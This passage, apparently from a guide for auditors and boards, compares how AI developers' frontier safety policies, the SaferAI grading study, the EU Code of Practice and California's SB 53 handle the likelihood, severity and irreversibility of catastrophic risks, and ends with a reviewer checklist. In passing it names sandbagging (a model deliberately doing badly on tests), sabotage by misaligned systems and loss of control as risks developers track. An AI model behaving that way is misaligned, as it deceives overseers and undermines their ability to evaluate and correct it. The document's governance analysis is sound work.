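Managers may also count only the company's own losses. If the company is worth $10 billion, D's control then avoids at most $2 million in losses a year for $10 million, a return of 0.2 even at the central estimate. Reserving money in advance makes it harder for managers to use this narrower calculation when budgets are tight.

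NIST's guidance allows a reserve but doesn't require one. NIST ties resources to risk tolerance in MANAGE 1.2. Under MANAGE 2.1, it suggests that organizations work out how to allocate resources to systems "with high uncertainty or where risk management is insufficient", which would include a model that might enable D. Neither entry mentions a share of the budget.

In the example, ordinary users would lose nothing if the company kept a reserve, because a company with $12 million could hold $10 million for the separate list and still afford the controls for A and B. But the reserve would not guarantee any spending on D. If the company used D's low estimate, D's return would be 0.4 and C's would be 5, so the whole $10 million would go to C. The company would therefore need to set aside part of the reserve for risks whose likelihood is "not established", and spend it on studies or on safeguards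 that would be hard to add later.

Any particular share is arbitrary, and the company can end up spending a protected budget on controls that achieve little. It can limit this by setting a minimum and a maximum and reviewing both each year. At each review, it would compare what the last $1 million achieved on the separate list with what another $1 million would have achieved on the ordinary one. If the ordinary list would have given the better return even using the high estimate for D, the reserve is too large.

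## Judging whether an AI developer has prioritized catastrophic risks

An auditor checking how a developer treated a risk like D will usually start with the developer's frontier safety policy, a public document on how the company manages catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A policy shows which risks a company has promised to track but rarely shows how the company ranked them. A regulator or board member therefore also needs the risk register, the estimates behind it and a record of the decisions that followed.

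### How four developers choose which risks to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, called Tracked Categories. To qualify, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A rare harm can qualify because OpenAI has to judge whether it is plausible but doesn't have to put a number on its likelihood.

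Irreversibility counts for little under this test, because an immediate harm meets the same criterion even if people could repair it. The requirement that a risk be measurable is a bigger problem, because it can exclude a severe risk that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI puts some of these risks in a second group, Research Categories, and is developing threat models and tests for them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks in this group, along with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An auditor should ask how much money OpenAI spends on these risks and which safeguards it applies to them.

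OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Risk D would qualify, but risk C, at $5 billion, would not. OpenAI still tracks cyber capabilities because it classifies what a model can do rather than individual incidents.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, but said the older document remained the foundation of its approach. The new document has a much lower threshold, close to the one in SB 53, so C is large enough to count. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model.

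OpenAI, however, publishes only capability tiers and no probabilities. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A board member can't tell from that description whether OpenAI expects such help to cause a pandemic once in a hundred years or once in a million. The document doesn't mention irreversibility. It does describe a useful precaution. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

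Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) relies on written arguments and has four thresholds. They cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. At the first threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The developer therefore compares likelihoods without scoring them. The threshold for misaligned systems is met when sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible.

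That threshold concerns sabotage that would "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, so an auditor can test whether staff would detect sabotage in time.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, and analyze the risk that remains after safeguards. An auditor would look there for an estimate of D. None of the four thresholds specifically covers cyberattacks by users, so how Anthropic treats C would depend on the criteria in the Risk Report.

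Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to "critical capability levels". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the company links these levels to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. It gives no probabilities, and it sets no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk because it considers its misalignment levels still exploratory. It does cite permanence as a reason for stronger security, since the theft of a very capable model could have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI.

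Stelling and colleagues report that NVIDIA gives risks explicit scores, defining risk as likelihood × severity × observability, although the scores don't seem to be based on risk models or scenarios. The formula resembles one that carmakers dropped in 2019, which also multiplied three scores.

Adding a third factor can change how the invented risks rank. Suppose a company takes the five-by-five matrix and multiplies each score by a rank for how hard the harm is to observe. The ranks here are assumptions, not NVIDIA's. A gets 1 because customers complain about it at once, B and C get 3, and D gets 5 because a group making a pathogen would hide its work. The scores become 20 for A, 45 for B, 30 for C and 25 for D. The pandemic (D) now ranks above faulty advice (A) but still behind the leak and the grid attack.

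| Policy | Likelihood | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | replaced by a plausibility test | an alternative to "immediate" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | estimated for three kinds of risk, but no figures published | not mentioned |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | argued in words; plausibility for misaligned systems | part of one threshold |
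| Google DeepMind, as assessed in 2025 | no published estimate | a reason for stronger security |
| NVIDIA, as assessed in 2025 | one of three factors in a score | no separate factor |

### How the companies scored on prioritization

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded all twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each policy scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher graded the first three groups, another graded governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

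One criterion is "prioritization of severe and probable risks". For full marks, a company has to assign a severity and a probability to each of its risk models, publish both, and focus on the risks with the worst combination of the two. It can give the scores in words or numbers, but must estimate them as if no safeguards were in place.

| Score on this criterion | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | Cohere |
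| 50% | Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| 0% | Magic, Naver |

A score of 10% means that a company barely acknowledged the practice. Four companies received it, including two of the best-known frontier developers.

These results hardly affect the overall grades. The criterion makes up 15% of the mark for risk-modeling methodology, which is 40% of the mark for risk modeling, which is 40% of the mark for identifying risks, which is a quarter of the total. It therefore counts for 0.6% of the overall grade. Anthropic came first overall with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, although Cohere did best on prioritization. A regulator who wants to know whether a company has prioritized its risks should therefore ignore the overall grade.

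Cohere's result also shows why a high score doesn't guarantee sensible priorities. The company rates the likelihood and severity of potential harms from low to very high. But it excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because studies of their likelihood are immature. A separate list is meant to prevent this mistake. A company could also earn a high score with the five-by-five matrix, since the criterion gives credit for combining severity and probability whether or not the result ranks risks correctly.

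The requirement to estimate risk without safeguards is worth copying. Suppose D's likelihood of 0.05% assumes safeguards that stop four out of five attempts to get decisive help. Without them, the likelihood would be about 0.25% and the expected loss $2.5 billion instead of $500 million. A manager who sees only the lower figures might decide that D is under control and cut the safeguards that keep them low.

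The companies did even worse on related criteria. None scored above 10% for attaching a probability to the harm it would tolerate, or for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

### Which policies have changed since

The evaluators graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the early versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. One remaining commitment to delay applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause in other circumstances.

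The new version is weaker on pausing but gives outsiders more to check, because Anthropic must now explain in its Risk Reports why it chose particular threats. The company must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on that comparison with competitors, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. The old score of 25% is weak evidence of how version 3.4 would score.

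OpenAI's 10% score predates its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's statement that OpenAI estimates probabilities might now raise that score, but the company still hasn't published the figures required for full marks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its older policy in August 2026, after an upcoming model, Astra, neared the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet that threshold. An auditor should record which version of a policy applied on the date of each decision.

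### Poor practice or poor disclosure

A low score is direct evidence only of poor disclosure. Stelling and colleagues graded only the published policies, not internal documents, research papers or reports on individual models. They acknowledge that a company may do more in private than it promises in public, or may break its promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

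They still argue that a low score matters, because companies ought to document these practices publicly. That is a fair standard for accountability, but a low score doesn't show that a company has neglected a risk. OpenAI, for example, may well have a careful estimate of biological risk that it hasn't published.

An auditor with access to those files can check whether the company has an estimate for D that predates the release decision and includes a range and the reasons for it. If it does, the company did the work but failed to disclose it. If staff write the estimate only after the auditor asks for it, the work had not been done. The auditor also has to judge the estimate's quality, which the evaluators did not attempt.

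There are other reasons for some caution about the study. Graders could reasonably disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its policy, and G42 came third overall. Raters who look at other evidence get different results. Meta scored 21% in this study but 5% on AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' wider safety work.

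Board members should pay close attention to the results on independence. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Unless these companies have undisclosed arrangements, the people who estimate catastrophic risks may have no one else in the company checking their work.

### What the EU Code requires

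Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code has more explicit requirements on likelihood than most company policies do. Measure 3.4 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each "systemic risk", the Code's term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models.

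Under the Code, signatories can present their risk estimates as a matrix, a risk score or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format, using words or numbers. "Unlikely" paired with "high impact" would be enough. A company could therefore submit the five-by-five matrix that ranked D last without breaking the rule on format.

A regulator could still object to the method, because Measure 3.4 also calls for state-of-the-art estimation. The Code describes state of the art as work that "goes beyond best practice", as quoted in a template for company frameworks by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Multiplying category ranks would probably not meet that description, because researchers have documented the method's faults for well over a decade.

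Irreversibility has a modest role in the Code. Signatories always assess four kinds of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. When they look for other risks, they consider how hard the harm would be to reverse, among other characteristics. They decide whether a risk is acceptable by using tiers that they define mainly by a model's capabilities, so a company can estimate a risk's probability without relying on that estimate in its decision.

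Signatories give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The AI Office is therefore better placed than an outside evaluator to ask for the missing probabilities.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it. In it, they must describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they choose safeguards, and how they review both before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. The law doesn't require them to estimate probabilities or rank catastrophic risks.

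These developers also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally. A company could do all this for D using only capability tests, without ever stating how likely a pandemic is.

A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop development if D's likelihood exceeds 0.1%. A regulator that compares a company only with its own promises will find fewer faults in a vaguer policy.

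### Where standards and frontier practice diverge

Under established standards, an organization first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then analyzes likelihood and consequences, and compares the results with the criteria. In their review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues warn that new safety practices at frontier developers often don't fit these standards and may even undermine them. For example, a company can apply capability thresholds without setting any limit on risk, which leaves an auditor who follows the standards with no criteria to compare the results with.

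The standards also have gaps. Most of those written for AI were meant for systems with a narrow purpose, and the usual first step is to define the system's intended use. Risks C and D come from misuse, so a company that assessed only the intended use would miss both.

The definition of risk can also mislead an auditor. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that follows ISO 31000 and lists only commercial objectives could rank D by its effect on revenue.

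Under ISO 31000, an organization can also "treat" a risk by accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Ziosi and colleagues leave out both options because neither reduces harm. A developer could, for instance, buy insurance against lawsuits and mark D as treated without making a pandemic any less likely.

The review sorts open problems by cause, which can help an auditor write a fair finding. Some exist because scientists don't agree on a method, some because frontier practice conflicts with established frameworks, and some because organizations don't apply methods that experts already accept. D's wide likelihood range is mainly a scientific problem that the company can't solve alone, but leaving out the reasons for the range is the company's own failure.

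### Applying the Berkeley Profile to released models

Barrett and colleagues published a new retrospective test for version 1.1 of their Profile, which applies the guidance to more recent models than the four in their 2023 trial. An outside reviewer can do something similar by checking a developer's documents for evidence of each of the Profile's minimum practices.

The policies described above only partly meet the Profile's criteria. The Profile asks developers to track important risks that they can't yet measure, which OpenAI's Research Categories partly do. It also asks for limits on unacceptable risk. Every company in SaferAI's evaluation says at least something about what it wants to prevent, but none sets a clear maximum probability.

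Public documents can show that a practice exists, but not that it changed the order in which a developer addressed its risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the safeguards a developer considered, the alternatives, and the reasons for its choice, and such a record would be better evidence. They accept that sensitive details may be left out of the published version, especially if auditors can see them.

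### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can start with one catastrophic risk and one ordinary risk from the same register, and ask these questions about both.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| How did the company decide which risks to list? | It left out a severe scenario because nobody could measure it. |
| What supports the likelihood rating? | A catastrophic risk has a low score with no stated basis for its likelihood. |
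| Does the likelihood assume that safeguards work? | The register has a single figure, and staff can't say which case it describes. |
| Can the impact scale tell a disaster from a much larger one? | A $50 million leak and a pandemic share the top level. |
| Could anyone repair the harm? | The plan is to improve safeguards after the first incident. |
| Did the team add up related scenarios before ranking them? | Ten pathogens each rank low, and no entry covers them together. |
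| When did the company set its limit for acceptable risk? | The limit is newer than the test results it applies to. |
| Who can challenge the estimate? | The manager responsible for the release made the estimate and approved it. |
| Did the ranking change a decision? | No budget, safeguard or release date changed because of it. |
| What changed in the latest version of the policy? | A commitment disappeared and nobody recorded why. |
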